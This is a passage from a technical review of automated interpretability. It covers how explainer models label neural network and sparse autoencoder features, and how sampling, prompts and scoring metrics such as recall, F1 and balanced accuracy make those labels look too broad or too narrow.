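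Strong examples don't guarantee a narrow label either. Neuronpedia's labels are based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly, yet its label for one feature in the model Qwen3-4B is "English negative contractions using 'n't'". *SAGE* (2025), which describes a system that tests its own labels on new text, found that the feature fired on "can't" but had zero activation on "won't" and "don't". The explainer had named a whole grammatical class instead of the one word.

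### The text from which the examples come

Researchers have to choose a collection of text to search before they can choose strong or varied passages from it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* showed why this choice matters in 2021, two years before OpenAI had GPT-4 label neurons. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran a large set of sentences through BERT, an early language model from Google, picked a neuron in its last layer and read the sentences that activated it most. The sentences seemed to share a clear pattern, but the pattern was illusory and depended on the dataset.

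Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space and partly to the text datasets. Common datasets contain only narrow slices of all possible English sentences, so a pattern may hold in one dataset and fail in others. They advised researchers to use several datasets.

The illusion can make a label too narrow. Suppose a neuron fires on any close contest. The passages that activate it most strongly might all be about football in a collection of sports reports and about elections in a collection of political news. The label "football" or "elections" would score well on new passages from its own collection, so ordinary testing would not reveal the problem. Gao and colleagues later used "illusion" for a different error, in which a pattern seems obvious from random activating passages but the label it suggests is too broad.

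The collection also determines which features can get a label. Paulo and colleagues drew their sample from RedPajama, a large collection of web text, and 15% of the Gemma features never fired on it. On the Pile, a mixed collection closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. The features that fired got labels of similar quality, with median detection scores of 0.74 for RedPajama and 0.76 for the Pile. But both collections are large and varied, so this comparison is weak evidence of what would happen with a specialised one.

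### How much the scores depend on these choices

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how much label scores change when researchers vary the pipeline and keep the SAE fixed. The team, from ETH Zürich, studied roughly 250 features at a time in each of two models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B. They varied four things:

- The collection of text (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub).
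- The draw of examples, with five random sets of ten passages from each feature's 100 strongest.
- The explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini).
- The wording of the label, with three paraphrases of each one.

For each choice, they calculated the intraclass correlation:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between features and σ²_within is the variance of the same feature's score when the choice changes. A value near 1 means that changing the choice shifts a feature's score very little compared with the differences between features. The team counts values of at least 0.75 as good and values below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is no stable difference between features. Each table cell gives the value for Pythia and then for Apertus. Purity measures whether a feature's strongest activations fall on the passages that best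 express its label.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

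Changing the examples or the collection almost completely reshuffled the features. Changing the explainer had less effect, and rewording the label had the least, except on fuzzing, which was unreliable throughout. A low value for the collection isn't always a fault, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But simulation scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

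The type of SAE had little effect in comparison. The team scored features from three types and estimated how much of the variance in scores came from each source. The type of SAE accounted for at most 3% in seven of the eight combinations of model and score. The exception was detection on Apertus, where the full results give 15% and the main text gives 11%. The draw of examples accounted for about half the variance in simulation scores and more than 60% in purity, while the collection was the largest source for detection. These shares are approximate because the team didn't test every combination of choices.

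None of this directly measures how broad the labels are. A new draw changes both the passages shown to the explainer and those used for testing, and the test passages seem to be the main source of noise. For one Pythia feature, five draws led to almost identical labels, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. All the draws came from the 100 strongest passages, so the experiment doesn't compare strong examples with varied ones.

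The results limit what anyone can conclude from a single score. If a broad and a narrow label for the same feature score 0.70 and 0.65 on one sample of passages, another sample could easily reverse the order. The detection scores here came from only 20 passages per feature. Paulo and colleagues used 200 and averaged over more than 500 features, so their comparison of sampling methods should be less noisy.

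The labels themselves also changed. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, labels for the same Pythia feature averaged 0.94 between paraphrases, 0.89 between draws, 0.85 between explainers and 0.84 between collections. So changing the collection of text altered the label about as much as changing the explainer. But this measure doesn't show whether the labels differed in breadth or in some other way.

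### The level at which models name things

Labels should tend towards the basic level if explainers, like people, usually name things at that level. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, looked for this habit in two models that accept images, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo 7B-D. They showed each model 50 photographs from each of 565 everyday categories in Ecoset, a public image collection, and asked it to "describe the main subject in this image in minimal words". They then checked whether the answer contained Ecoset's name for the category.

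Llama's answer contained the basic-level name for 60% of the photographs and Molmo's for 52%. Sawyer and colleagues conclude that both models prefer the basic level, as people do. The preference looks much weaker than in the 1976 experiment, where almost 99% of the names people wrote were basic. The models' percentages are also hard to interpret, because the remaining answers could be broader, narrower, wrong or a different word for the same thing, and the study doesn't separate these cases.

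Another difficulty is that some of the names Sawyer and colleagues counted as basic might not be basic by the original definition. Rosch and colleagues identified basic categories by their shared attributes, and found that the names of these categories were often not the most common words. Ecoset's categories were chosen by how often people use the word and how concrete it is, and they include animals as specific as "antelope" and "anteater".

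They also asked each model to name a relevant kind of expert, introduce itself as one, and then describe the picture. The share of basic names fell from 60% to 54% for Llama and from 52% to 49% for Molmo. Tanaka and Taylor found a change in the same direction in bird and dog experts, but this study doesn't show that the new names were narrower. Answers were also limited to 30 tokens, and the introduction used some of them, so a few descriptions may have ended before naming the object.

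*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) found a similar pattern in text. It gave language models Italian names for specific kinds of things, supplied by people, and tested whether the models could identify the broader categories they belong to. The models were better at identifying the basic category, such as "fir", than the superordinate one, such as "plant". The study suggests that the models may have seen specific names next to basic ones more often during training. These results do not show which category a model would choose for a label.

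Earlier research reviewed by Sawyer and colleagues found that language models are also somewhat sensitive to typicality, treating some members of a category as better examples than others. It found a stronger effect in models trained on both images and text. Researchers could use existing typicality ratings to test whether feature labels fit typical cases better than marginal ones. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) has digitised and released several classic sets, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's data and one of 552 items in ten categories.

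No one appears to have directly tested whether explainers label network features at the basic level, so applying these studies to feature labels is still an inference. A test would need features at several levels, for example one that fires on beagles, one on dogs and one on mammals. If explainers tend towards the basic level, they should label both the beagle and mammal features "dog", which is too broad for the first and too narrow for the second. If they instead prefer broad labels at every level, the beagle label should still be too broad, but the mammal label should be either correct or too broad.

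Such a drift would matter more in larger dictionaries. *FADE* reports worse results for the labels of larger SAEs and suggests that these SAEs divide concepts more finely among their features. Text generated from a slightly inaccurate label might still activate a feature in a small SAE but fail to activate the narrower feature in a large one. For example, the label "dog" would be a small error for a feature that fires on most dogs but a serious one for a feature that fires only on beagles.

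### Instructions and length

The explainer's instructions can also change how broad a label is. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, warns that labels written by language models are highly sensitive to the prompt. Depending on the instructions, the labels may be too general to tell several concepts apart or too specific to be useful.

Several instructions in Paulo and colleagues' explainer prompt could affect how broad a label is. The explainer must write a "short and concise" label, must not list possible interpretations, and must summarise patterns instead of giving examples of important tokens. If a feature has two unrelated meanings, the explainer has to leave one out or name a wider category that contains both. If a feature fires on one word, the instruction to summarise could lead the explainer to name the word's class instead of the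 word. These effects are plausible, but Paulo and colleagues didn't test the instructions separately.

Short labels are likely to favour common nouns because a noun names a whole category in one word, while anything narrower usually needs more words. In one example from Sawyer and colleagues, a model told to use minimal words wrote "an airplane on a runway". Without that instruction, a model described an Air Canada passenger plane, its lettering and the red maple leaf on its tail. The longer answer used both a specific name and the word "plane", and Sawyer and colleagues found no clear preference for the basic level in these longer answers. The request for few words therefore helped produce the basic-level preference they measured.

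However, shortness alone can't explain every broad label, because the label "can't" is both shorter and more accurate than "English negative contractions using 'n't'". A word limit should do the most harm when a feature depends on two things at once, such as plural nouns in algebra, because the context is the easiest part to leave out.

EleutherAI's labels became vaguer when it asked the explainer to reason step by step, apparently because the explainer focused on irrelevant details. The explainer had to list important tokens and look for shared properties before writing the label. EleutherAI thought that the explainer's size, or the compression used to run it with fewer computing resources, might be responsible.

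Step-by-step reasoning made little difference in the later experiments of Paulo and colleagues. The median fuzzing score was 0.76 with or without it, and the detection score was 0.73 with it and 0.74 without. They left it out of their main experiments because it took much more time and computing power.

Reasoning could also make labels too narrow. The worked example in the explainer's prompt shows three passages with idioms, such as "over the moon". The sample answer identifies the idioms, then checks for anything missed and adds that the passages convey positive sentiment. The final label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment", which would exclude idioms about failure or grief. Three passages are very little evidence for that restriction, and an explainer that follows the example may add similar restrictions to other labels.

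### Grading labels for excess breadth

Some researchers now grade labels for breadth before they use them. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a label directly from a feature's decoder direction, the pattern that the feature adds when the SAE reconstructs an activation. The model receives no passages, so the sampling of examples can affect its labels only through the Neuronpedia labels it was trained on.

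Meng and colleagues first checked by hand 200 Neuronpedia features from one layer of Gemma 3 27B. For 155, even the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate label. Those 23 are 11.5% of the sample, though the whole sample comes from a single SAE.

They then had another language model, from the Qwen3 family, grade the labels against up to 12 of the strongest passages for each feature. One of the grades is for specificity, on a scale from 1 to 5:

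| Grade | Label |
|---|---|
| 5 | Precise and nearly complete |
| 4 | Clear, but slightly too broad |
| 3 | Useful, but moderately broad |
| 2 | A vague umbrella term |
| 1 | Unusably broad, or a list of unrelated things |

A label such as "sentence endings" could get a specificity grade of at most 2 unless it named something more concrete that the marked tokens shared. In the first round, a label needed grades of at least 3 for specificity and 3 for the consistency of the passages, and it had to match at least three quarters of them. The second round used up to eight passages and raised these minimums to 4, 4 and seven eighths. For the strictest test sets, both grades had to be 5.

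This filter should remove the vaguest labels, but the judge is given no passages where the feature is silent, so it has to infer excess breadth from the wording. If every passage contained "can't", the judge might identify "negative contractions" as wider than necessary, but it could also treat the excess as slight and give the label a 4, which would be enough for the training set. There is no corresponding scale for labels that are too narrow. They lose marks only if they fail to match some of the passages that activate the feature most strongly, which are the ones a narrow label is most likely to match.

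The trained model sometimes wrote narrower labels than Neuronpedia. It labeled one feature "forever", where Neuronpedia had "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and another "lively atmosphere", where Neuronpedia had "energetic social activities and atmospheres". The narrower labels fit the strongest passages better, because the most active token in them was always "forever" for the first feature and "lively" for the second. However, Meng and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and compared the labels only with strong activations. If the first feature also fires weakly on "eternal", Neuronpedia's broader label might better describe everything that activates it.

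## Which scores reward broad labels and which reward narrow ones

Researchers use scores to choose between labels, explainers and prompts. If a score hardly drops when a label becomes too broad, researchers who choose by that score will accept broad labels even when a better label is available. How far the score drops depends on its formula and on the test inputs.

### Two wrong labels for "don't stop"

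Suppose a collection contains 100,000 texts, and "stop" occurs in 1,000 of them. A feature fires on 100 of these, where "stop" follows "don't" or "won't". Label A, "stop", is too broad because it covers all 1,000 texts. Label B, "'stop' after 'don't'", is too narrow because it covers only 60 of the 100 texts where the feature fires, and no others.

The numbers are hypothetical, but the example is based on a neuron that Leo Gao found in the OpenAI project. Gao and colleagues used that neuron in 2024 to argue that the simulation score depends disproportionately on recall. EleutherAI then replaced "can't" with "won't" and added the narrow label so that one example would show both mistakes.

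The table scores the two labels on all 100,000 texts, with an activation of 1 where the feature fires and 0 elsewhere.

| Measure | What it computes | A: "stop" | B: "stop" after "don't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of firing texts that the label covers | 1 | 0.60 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and specificity | 0.995 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | Share of all texts that the label classifies correctly | 0.991 | 0.9996 |
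| Precision | Share of covered texts on which the feature fires | 0.10 | 1 |
| Mean activation difference | Average activation on covered texts minus the average on the rest | 0.10 | 0.9996 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Intersection over union | Texts in both sets divided by texts in at least one | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Correlation | Pearson correlation between coverage and activation | 0.31 | 0.77 |
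| Cosine similarity | Texts in both sets divided by √(covered texts × firing texts) | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| AUPRC | Area under the curve of precision against recall | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Recall and balanced accuracy are higher for the broad label. Label A's 900 wrong texts barely lower its specificity, because they are less than 1% of the silent texts. Accuracy is close to 1 for both labels and is a poor measure of either. A label that covered no texts would have an accuracy of 0.999, higher than label A's.

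The other measures rank label B first, but not all of them favour narrow labels. Label A has the larger error, since it covers ten times too many texts, while label B misses fewer than half of the firing ones. A label that covered only 10 of the 100 firing texts would have an F1 of 0.18, the same as label A, so F1 treats a tenfold excess and a tenfold shortfall alike. Precision does favour narrow labels, and would give even this one a perfect score.

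Like cue validity, recall can't fall when a category widens, so even the label "English text" would have perfect recall for this feature.

### Labels and features as lists of numbers

Oikarinen and colleagues tested these measures systematically. They first showed that nearly all published ways of judging a label have the same form, a score s(a, c) computed from two vectors over a set of n inputs. The activation vector a lists how strongly the feature responds to each input, and the concept vector c lists the probability that the label applies to each input.

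In the most common evaluation with human raters, people see the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether the label fits them. Their answers supply the entries of c for those inputs only, and the score is the share that fit. This score is recall, so it is biased towards broad labels whether the raters are people or a language model. In the simulation method of Bills and colleagues, c contains GPT-4's predicted activations and s is the Pearson correlation.

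Two evaluations can thus differ in the function s, the source of c, the unit they score (a token or a whole passage) and the collection of inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues focused on the function and compared 18 measures. Some came from 19 earlier methods, and others were standard statistics, such as AUPRC, that they had not found in earlier work on labels. For measures that need yes-or-no activations, they counted the strongest few per cent of activations as firing. They usually chose the exact cutoff for each measure using neurons that they then excluded from the tests.

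The framework covers labels for what activates a feature. Labels for what a feature does to the model's output need other tests.

### Halving and doubling a correct label

Oikarinen and colleagues start from a correct label and make it worse in a known direction. A sound measure should then give the altered label a lower score.

The Missing Labels Test imitates a label that is too narrow. It removes each covered input with probability one half:

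c⁻ᵢ = cᵢ with probability 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The Extra Labels Test imitates a label that is too broad. It adds random inputs until the label covers about twice as many as before. With |c| for the number of inputs that the correct label covers:

c⁺ᵢ = 1 if cᵢ = 1; otherwise 1 with probability |c| / (n − |c|), and 0 if not

Either test then computes the average change in the score for neuron k, where c± stands for the altered vector:

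Δs(k) = E[s(aₖ, c±) − s(aₖ, c)]

Each test's result is the percentage of neurons whose score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.001. A measure passes if its result is above 90% on both tests, with real neurons and with simulated ones.

The real neurons came from eight settings, six with images and two with text. The text settings used the final-layer neurons of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL that predict the 500 most common tokens. The simulated neurons match their labels perfectly and fire on 0.01% to 49.9% of inputs. Each table cell gives the percentage for real neurons first, then for simulated ones.

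| Measure | Missing Labels | Extra Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 94 / 100 | 100 / 100 | Passes |
| Intersection over union | 94 / 100 | 100 / 100 | Passes |
| Correlation | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99 / 100 | 99 / 100 | Passes |
| AUPRC | 96 / 100 | 99 / 100 | Passes |
| Recall | 99 / 100 | 0 / 0 | Leans broad |
| Balanced accuracy | 99 / 100 | 54 / 60 | Leans broad |
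| AUC | 95 / 100 | 59 / 60 | Leans broad |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88 / 100 | 60 / 44 | Leans broad |
| Precision | 46 / 0 | 100 / 100 | Leans narrow |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64 / 60 | 99.5 / 100 | Leans narrow |
| Inverse AUC | 53 / 60 | 100 / 100 | Leans narrow |
| Mean activation difference | 60 / 60 | 99 / 100 | Leans narrow |
| Accuracy | 24 / 60 | 70 / 70 | Fails both |
| Spearman correlation | 64 / 67 | 49 / 44 | Fails both |
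| Spearman, top-and-random | 80 / 100 | 60 / 20 | Fails both |
| WPMI | 96 / 100 | 59 / 100 | Unclear |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99 / 100 | 96 / 89.5 | Unclear |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, equals balanced accuracy when a label gives only yes-or-no answers. The "inverse" measures treat the label as the truth and the feature as the prediction, rather than the reverse. Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of values. Weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI) rewards a label for applying to the inputs that make the feature fire and subtracts an adjustable penalty if the label applies to many inputs overall. WPMI passes with some penalty settings but not others. "Top-and-random" measures use a sample that is half strongly activating inputs and half random ones.

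A result near 50% can mean that a measure doesn't respond to the change. Removing half of a label's inputs at random leaves its precision the same on average. On real data, precision rises slightly for some neurons and falls slightly for others by chance, which is why it scores 46% on the Missing Labels Test rather than 0%.

The result for Spearman correlation may be partly due to how the team ranked tied inputs. If tied inputs share their average rank, Spearman correlation and ordinary correlation are identical for yes-or-no data. The simulated neurons gave yes-or-no data, yet the two measures had very different results, which suggests that the team gave tied inputs different ranks.

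F1 also failed in one setting, which the averages don't show. For final-layer neurons of a network trained to recognise places, F1 fell for only 57% of neurons on the Missing Labels Test, while AUPRC fell for 84%. A strict cutoff for firing could explain this. Suppose a label covers 1,000 images but the neuron's activation passes the cutoff on only 10 of them. F1 is then 0.0198, and halving the label reduces it to 0.0196, too small a drop to count. Correlation needs no cutoff and fell for 99% of these neurons. When using F1, it is therefore worth checking how many inputs pass the cutoff.

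The settings with hidden neurons also gave F1 and intersection over union an advantage. Nobody knows the correct label for a hidden neuron, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the candidate with the highest intersection over union. Changing that label at random was almost certain to lower both measures. But both did well in most settings with known labels too, so this advantage can't explain the overall result.

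### Real broader and narrower categories

A real label that is too broad adds related inputs rather than random ones, as when "dog" on a beagle neuron adds other dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on an image model using categories from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a taxonomy. For 1,000 neurons that each detect one class of image, they replaced the correct label with the smallest category that contained it. For 400 neurons that detect wider categories, they replaced the correct label with its largest subcategory.

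No measure crossed the 90% mark when real categories replaced random additions. Recall still never fell for a broader label, and F1 fell for 99.8% of neurons. The share of neurons whose score fell rose from 0% to 65% for balanced accuracy, from 17% to 52% for AUC, and from 47% to 70% for top-and-random correlation. These shares may have risen simply because the real categories added more images than the random test did. In a separate experiment on neurons from the same image model, tripling the label instead of doubling it raised the share for balanced accuracy from 24% to 64%.

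A measure that favours broad labels can therefore still detect a label that is much too broad. It is least useful when a label is only one step too general, an error that drift towards the basic level would often produce.

### Why rare features cause the failures

Most of the failing measures do well on features that fire often. Suppose a feature fires on a share γ of n inputs and its label is exactly right. Doubling the label adds γn wrong inputs. Balanced accuracy compares them with all (1 − γ)n silent inputs, so specificity falls by γ / (1 − γ) and balanced accuracy by half of that:

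Fall in balanced accuracy = γ / (2(1 − γ))

Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, favours broad labels more as features become rarer. Suppose a label matches every input on which a feature fires, plus an equal number on which it doesn't. Compared with a perfect label, its balanced accuracy is lower by 0.5 if the feature fires on half of all inputs, but by only about 0.0005 if it fires on one in a thousand. Narrowing a perfect label to half the inputs on which the feature fires lowers balanced accuracy by 0.25 at any frequency, because recall drops from 1 to 0.5 and specificity doesn't change.

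Mean activation difference has the opposite problem. If a label is narrowed to half its inputs, the feature still fires on all the inputs that remain. The excluded inputs are counted with the very large group on which the feature is silent, and they hardly raise that group's average activation.

F1 avoids both problems because it leaves out inputs where the feature is inactive and the label doesn't apply. Halving or doubling the number of inputs a perfect label covers lowers F1 from 1 to 2/3, however rare the feature is. The table shows how far each score fell for the simulated neurons.

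| Measure | Change to the label | Fires on 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | Doubled | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0000 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | Doubled | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| Correlation, all inputs | Doubled | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.146 |
| F1 | Doubled | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0.333 |
| Mean activation difference | Halved | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
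| F1 | Halved | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.335 |

The real neurons show the same pattern. In a collection of bird photographs, each concept applied to at least 5% of the images, and balanced accuracy passed the Extra Labels Test on every neuron. In ImageNet, a large image collection where each class makes up about 0.1% of the images, it passed on only 24% of the final-layer neurons, and in the two GPT-2 models on about 10%.

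Recall and precision are exceptions, because each ignores one kind of error at every frequency.

Oikarinen and colleagues didn't test any SAE features, but the formula suggests how serious the problem would be. Many features in the Gemma dictionary fired at most 200 times in a sample of 10 million tokens. That sample makes 312,500 passages of 32 tokens, so such a feature fires on at most 0.064% of them. If a perfect label were broadened to cover twice as many passages, its balanced accuracy would fall by about 0.0003. Larger dictionaries have more specific features, so the usual scores would be even less likely to reveal a label that is too broad.

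### Top-and-random sampling

According to Atkinson and Feucht's (2024) course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, the OpenAI team favoured strong activations in its tests because most neurons fire so rarely that a random sample contains very few activations to predict. Many neurons also have several meanings, so no short label would fit everything they respond to. Testing mainly on the passages that activated a neuron most strongly showed how well the method might work if researchers solved that problem.

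A sample of this kind can reverse the ranking of the two "stop" labels. Suppose a test uses 25 texts that activate the feature and 25 random ones. Label A covers all 25 activating texts, so it makes a mistake only if a random text contains "stop" without activating the feature, which happens for 0.9% of texts. There is an 80% chance (0.991²⁵) that the sample contains no such text, and the correlation is then 1. One such text would lower it only to 0.96.

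Label B would typically cover 15 of the 25 activating texts, for a correlation of about 0.65. Over the whole collection, the correlations were 0.31 for A and 0.77 for B. With five random texts, as in the OpenAI scoring, only 4% of tests would include a "stop" that doesn't activate the feature.

The figure of 0.65 depends on the activating texts in the sample resembling the feature's other activating texts. If the feature fires most strongly after "don't" and only weakly after "won't", the strongest 25 texts might all fit label B. Label B would then also have a correlation of 1, since the random half would include a "won't stop" text only about 1% of the time. Top-and-random sampling can therefore also fail to detect that a label is too narrow, although the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues mainly showed a bias towards broad labels.

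*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), a study of image models, found that inputs causing lower activations are often very different from those causing the highest activations. It also found that the highest activations account for a very small percentage of a neuron's effect on the model.

Huang and colleagues had already found in 2023 that top-and-random scores were a poor guide to precision and recall. Their 300 high-scoring labels had an average F1 of only 0.56, compared with zero when they paired labels with random neurons. Among the 300, the correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1, so a higher simulation score didn't indicate a better F1. But all 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and this narrow range makes the correlation less informative than it would be across all neurons.

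They explained the discrepancy with the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If 0.1% of texts contain "2001", the chance that five random texts include one is only 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label could therefore get a perfect simulation score in almost every test, even though its precision is 0.5 on a set with equal numbers of the two years. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had claimed only that a score of 0.8 meant a label accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior".

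A biased score can also influence which features researchers study. The OpenAI project searched for combinations of neurons that were easier to explain, adjusting them repeatedly to increase the score. Atkinson and Feucht report that, in one layer, this raised the average top-and-random score from 0.147 for single neurons to 0.718 for the combinations. The higher score doesn't establish how precise the new labels were, because a label could be much too broad and still score well.

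Agreement with a newer score is little reassurance if both scores share the same bias. EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing, and treated this as a useful check on the new methods. But it warned that detection and fuzzing are biased towards recall and that random counterexamples are a poor test of precision. In fuzzing, even the wrongly marked tokens come from passages that activate the feature. For the "stop" feature, these tokens would usually be unrelated words nearby, which label A would correctly exclude.

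### Good formulas on unrepresentative samples

F1 passes both tests when the sample has the same proportions of firing and silent texts as the collection. Many researchers instead use equal numbers of each, so F1 doesn't reflect how rarely the feature fires. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), for example, reports F1 on samples of 50 firing and 50 random silent sequences for each of 400 features.

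On such a sample, the ranking of the two "stop" labels reverses again. Label A covers all 50 firing texts and, on average, fewer than one of the 50 silent ones, so its F1 is about 0.996. Label B covers about 30 of the firing texts, and its F1 is still about 0.75. On the full collection, the same formula gave 0.18 for A and 0.75 for B.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) has a judge read four texts that activate each feature and four that don't. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of active texts that match the label (recall) and the share of inactive texts that the judge correctly rejects (specificity, not precision). If the inactive texts were random, label A would have a perfect score 96% of the time, while label B would average about 0.72.

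A measure's name doesn't always match its formula. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the automated score in SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, as the "average precision" of a judge's predictions, but the formula it gives is accuracy, the share of sequences the judge classifies correctly. Accuracy fails both tests on a representative collection. On a sample with equal numbers of firing and silent texts, it equals balanced accuracy and tends to reward broad labels.

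AUC does not depend on the proportions in the sample. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses it for feature detection, ranking texts by the log odds that the scorer assigns to "yes" over "no". With random silent texts alone, label A would have an expected AUC of about 0.995, so only the study's harder set of negatives could show that the label is too broad.

Correcting for the unequal sampling helps but needs many texts. In a sample of 50 firing and 50 silent texts, each silent text represents 1,998 silent texts, including itself. If one of the sampled silent texts contains "stop", giving it that weight reduces label A's F1 to 0.09. But there is a 64% chance that none does, and F1 is then 1 even with the weights. The test would need about 1,100 random silent texts to include an average of ten with "stop". Deliberately choosing close negatives is one way to avoid needing so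 many.

Another approach is to sample the most informative inputs more often and then correct for the uneven sampling. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) does this for people rating labels of neurons in image models. The method estimates how well a label fits across all inputs, not just those that activate the neuron most strongly, at about a thirtieth of the cost of uniform sampling. Combining several people's ratings with a Bayesian model cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. These savings make it practical to measure more than recall with human raters, though the study doesn't test the method on SAE features in language models.

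Gao and colleagues found that measuring precision with GPT-4 simulations took too much computation, so they used simple token patterns as explanations instead of sentences. Their program found each pattern by shortening an activating passage to the shortest ending that still activated the feature, then testing which tokens it could replace with a wildcard. It built the patterns for a feature from up to 16 activating passages and measured recall on another 16. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

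Measuring both precision and recall also allowed a fair comparison between types of SAE. Gao and colleagues found that patterns for SAEs that keep only the strongest few features had more than 1.5 times the recall of patterns for standard SAEs and over 0.9 times the precision, so their F1 was higher. Recall alone would not have shown the small loss of precision. These patterns take little compute to check but can't express a topic or a tone, so the results may not apply to labels in ordinary English.

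### Finding the correct label among many

A useful measure should also pick out the correct label from a list. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on neurons whose function they knew, mostly in the final layers of networks, where each neuron stands for a class or a token. They scored every neuron with every candidate label and used AUPRC to measure how well the scores ranked correct pairs above incorrect ones. AUPRC is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 for a random one.

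The table gives the average over ten settings and the results for two of them. Both use the same image model and the images' true labels. One has only the 1,000 separate classes, and the other adds wider categories and neurons that detect them.

| Measure | Separate classes | With wider categories | Average of ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
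| AUPRC | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| F1 and intersection over union | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Mean activation difference | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.66 |

With separate classes, every measure in the table was almost perfect, because no candidate was a broader version of another. Adding broader categories reduced recall's score from 0.999 to 0.083, since "dog" has at least as high a recall as "beagle" for a beagle neuron. An evaluation that leaves out broad alternatives can therefore make recall look excellent. The two text settings, where recall scored 0.98 and 0.995, have this problem because their candidates were 500 different tokens.

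Full correlation was best on average, and the measures that passed both tests generally did better than the others. But the tests didn't predict how far a measure would fall with wider categories. Precision and mean activation difference both tend to reward narrow labels, and precision fell to 0.86 while mean activation difference fell to 0.19. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that final-layer neurons may differ from hidden neurons and SAE features. This ranking is therefore weaker evidence than the argument from rarity, which applies to any kind of feature.

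They treat passing the two tests as necessary for a reliable measure, but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes both, but it changes if every activation rises by the same amount, even though that doesn't change what the feature distinguishes. When they added 1 to all the activations in the bird model, cosine similarity's ranking score dropped from 0.90 to 0.04. Correlation subtracts the average first, so its score stayed at 0.89.

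Combining two measures with opposite biases often produces one that passes both tests, as F1 does by combining precision and recall. The harmonic mean of recall and inverse AUC also passed both tests on simulated neurons. With wider categories, its ranking score was 0.89 when the concept vector came from the true image labels. When the vector came from an image model, the score fell to 0.008, while F1 still scored 0.70 and AUPRC 0.75. Automated scoring of language-model features relies on such model judgements, so a measure used there also has to work despite the scorer's mistakes.

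## Choosing the counterexamples a label is tested on

Every detection test includes passages that don't activate the feature, and researchers usually pick these negatives at random. Some look instead for close negatives, which resemble the activating passages. Replacing random negatives with close ones can reverse the ranking of two labels, even when the scoring formula and the activating passages stay the same.

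### One formula, opposite rankings

The example feature fires on 100 of 100,000 texts, those where "stop" follows "don't" or "won't". Label A, "stop", covers those 100 texts and 900 others. Label B covers 60 of the 100 and nothing else. EleutherAI's 2024 detection test used 50 activating passages and 20 random non-activating ones for each feature, and reported balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity.

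In a random sample of 20 silent texts, an average of 0.18 would contain "stop", and 83% of such samples would contain none. Label A would therefore have an average balanced accuracy of 0.995, compared with 0.80 for label B. If all 20 silent texts contained "stop", label A would misclassify all of them. Its balanced accuracy would drop to 0.50, no better than guessing, while label B's would still be 0.80.

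Close negatives are also biased, but toward narrow labels. Suppose label C covers 10 of the 100 firing texts and no other texts. Its F1 over the whole collection is 0.18, the same as label A's. A scores far higher than C with random negatives (0.995 to 0.55) but slightly lower with close negatives (0.50 to 0.55).

If h is the share of the silent test texts that contain "stop", then:

Balanced accuracy of A = ½ [1 + (1 − h)] = 1 − h/2

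Labels B and C never cover a silent text, so their scores don't depend on h at all.

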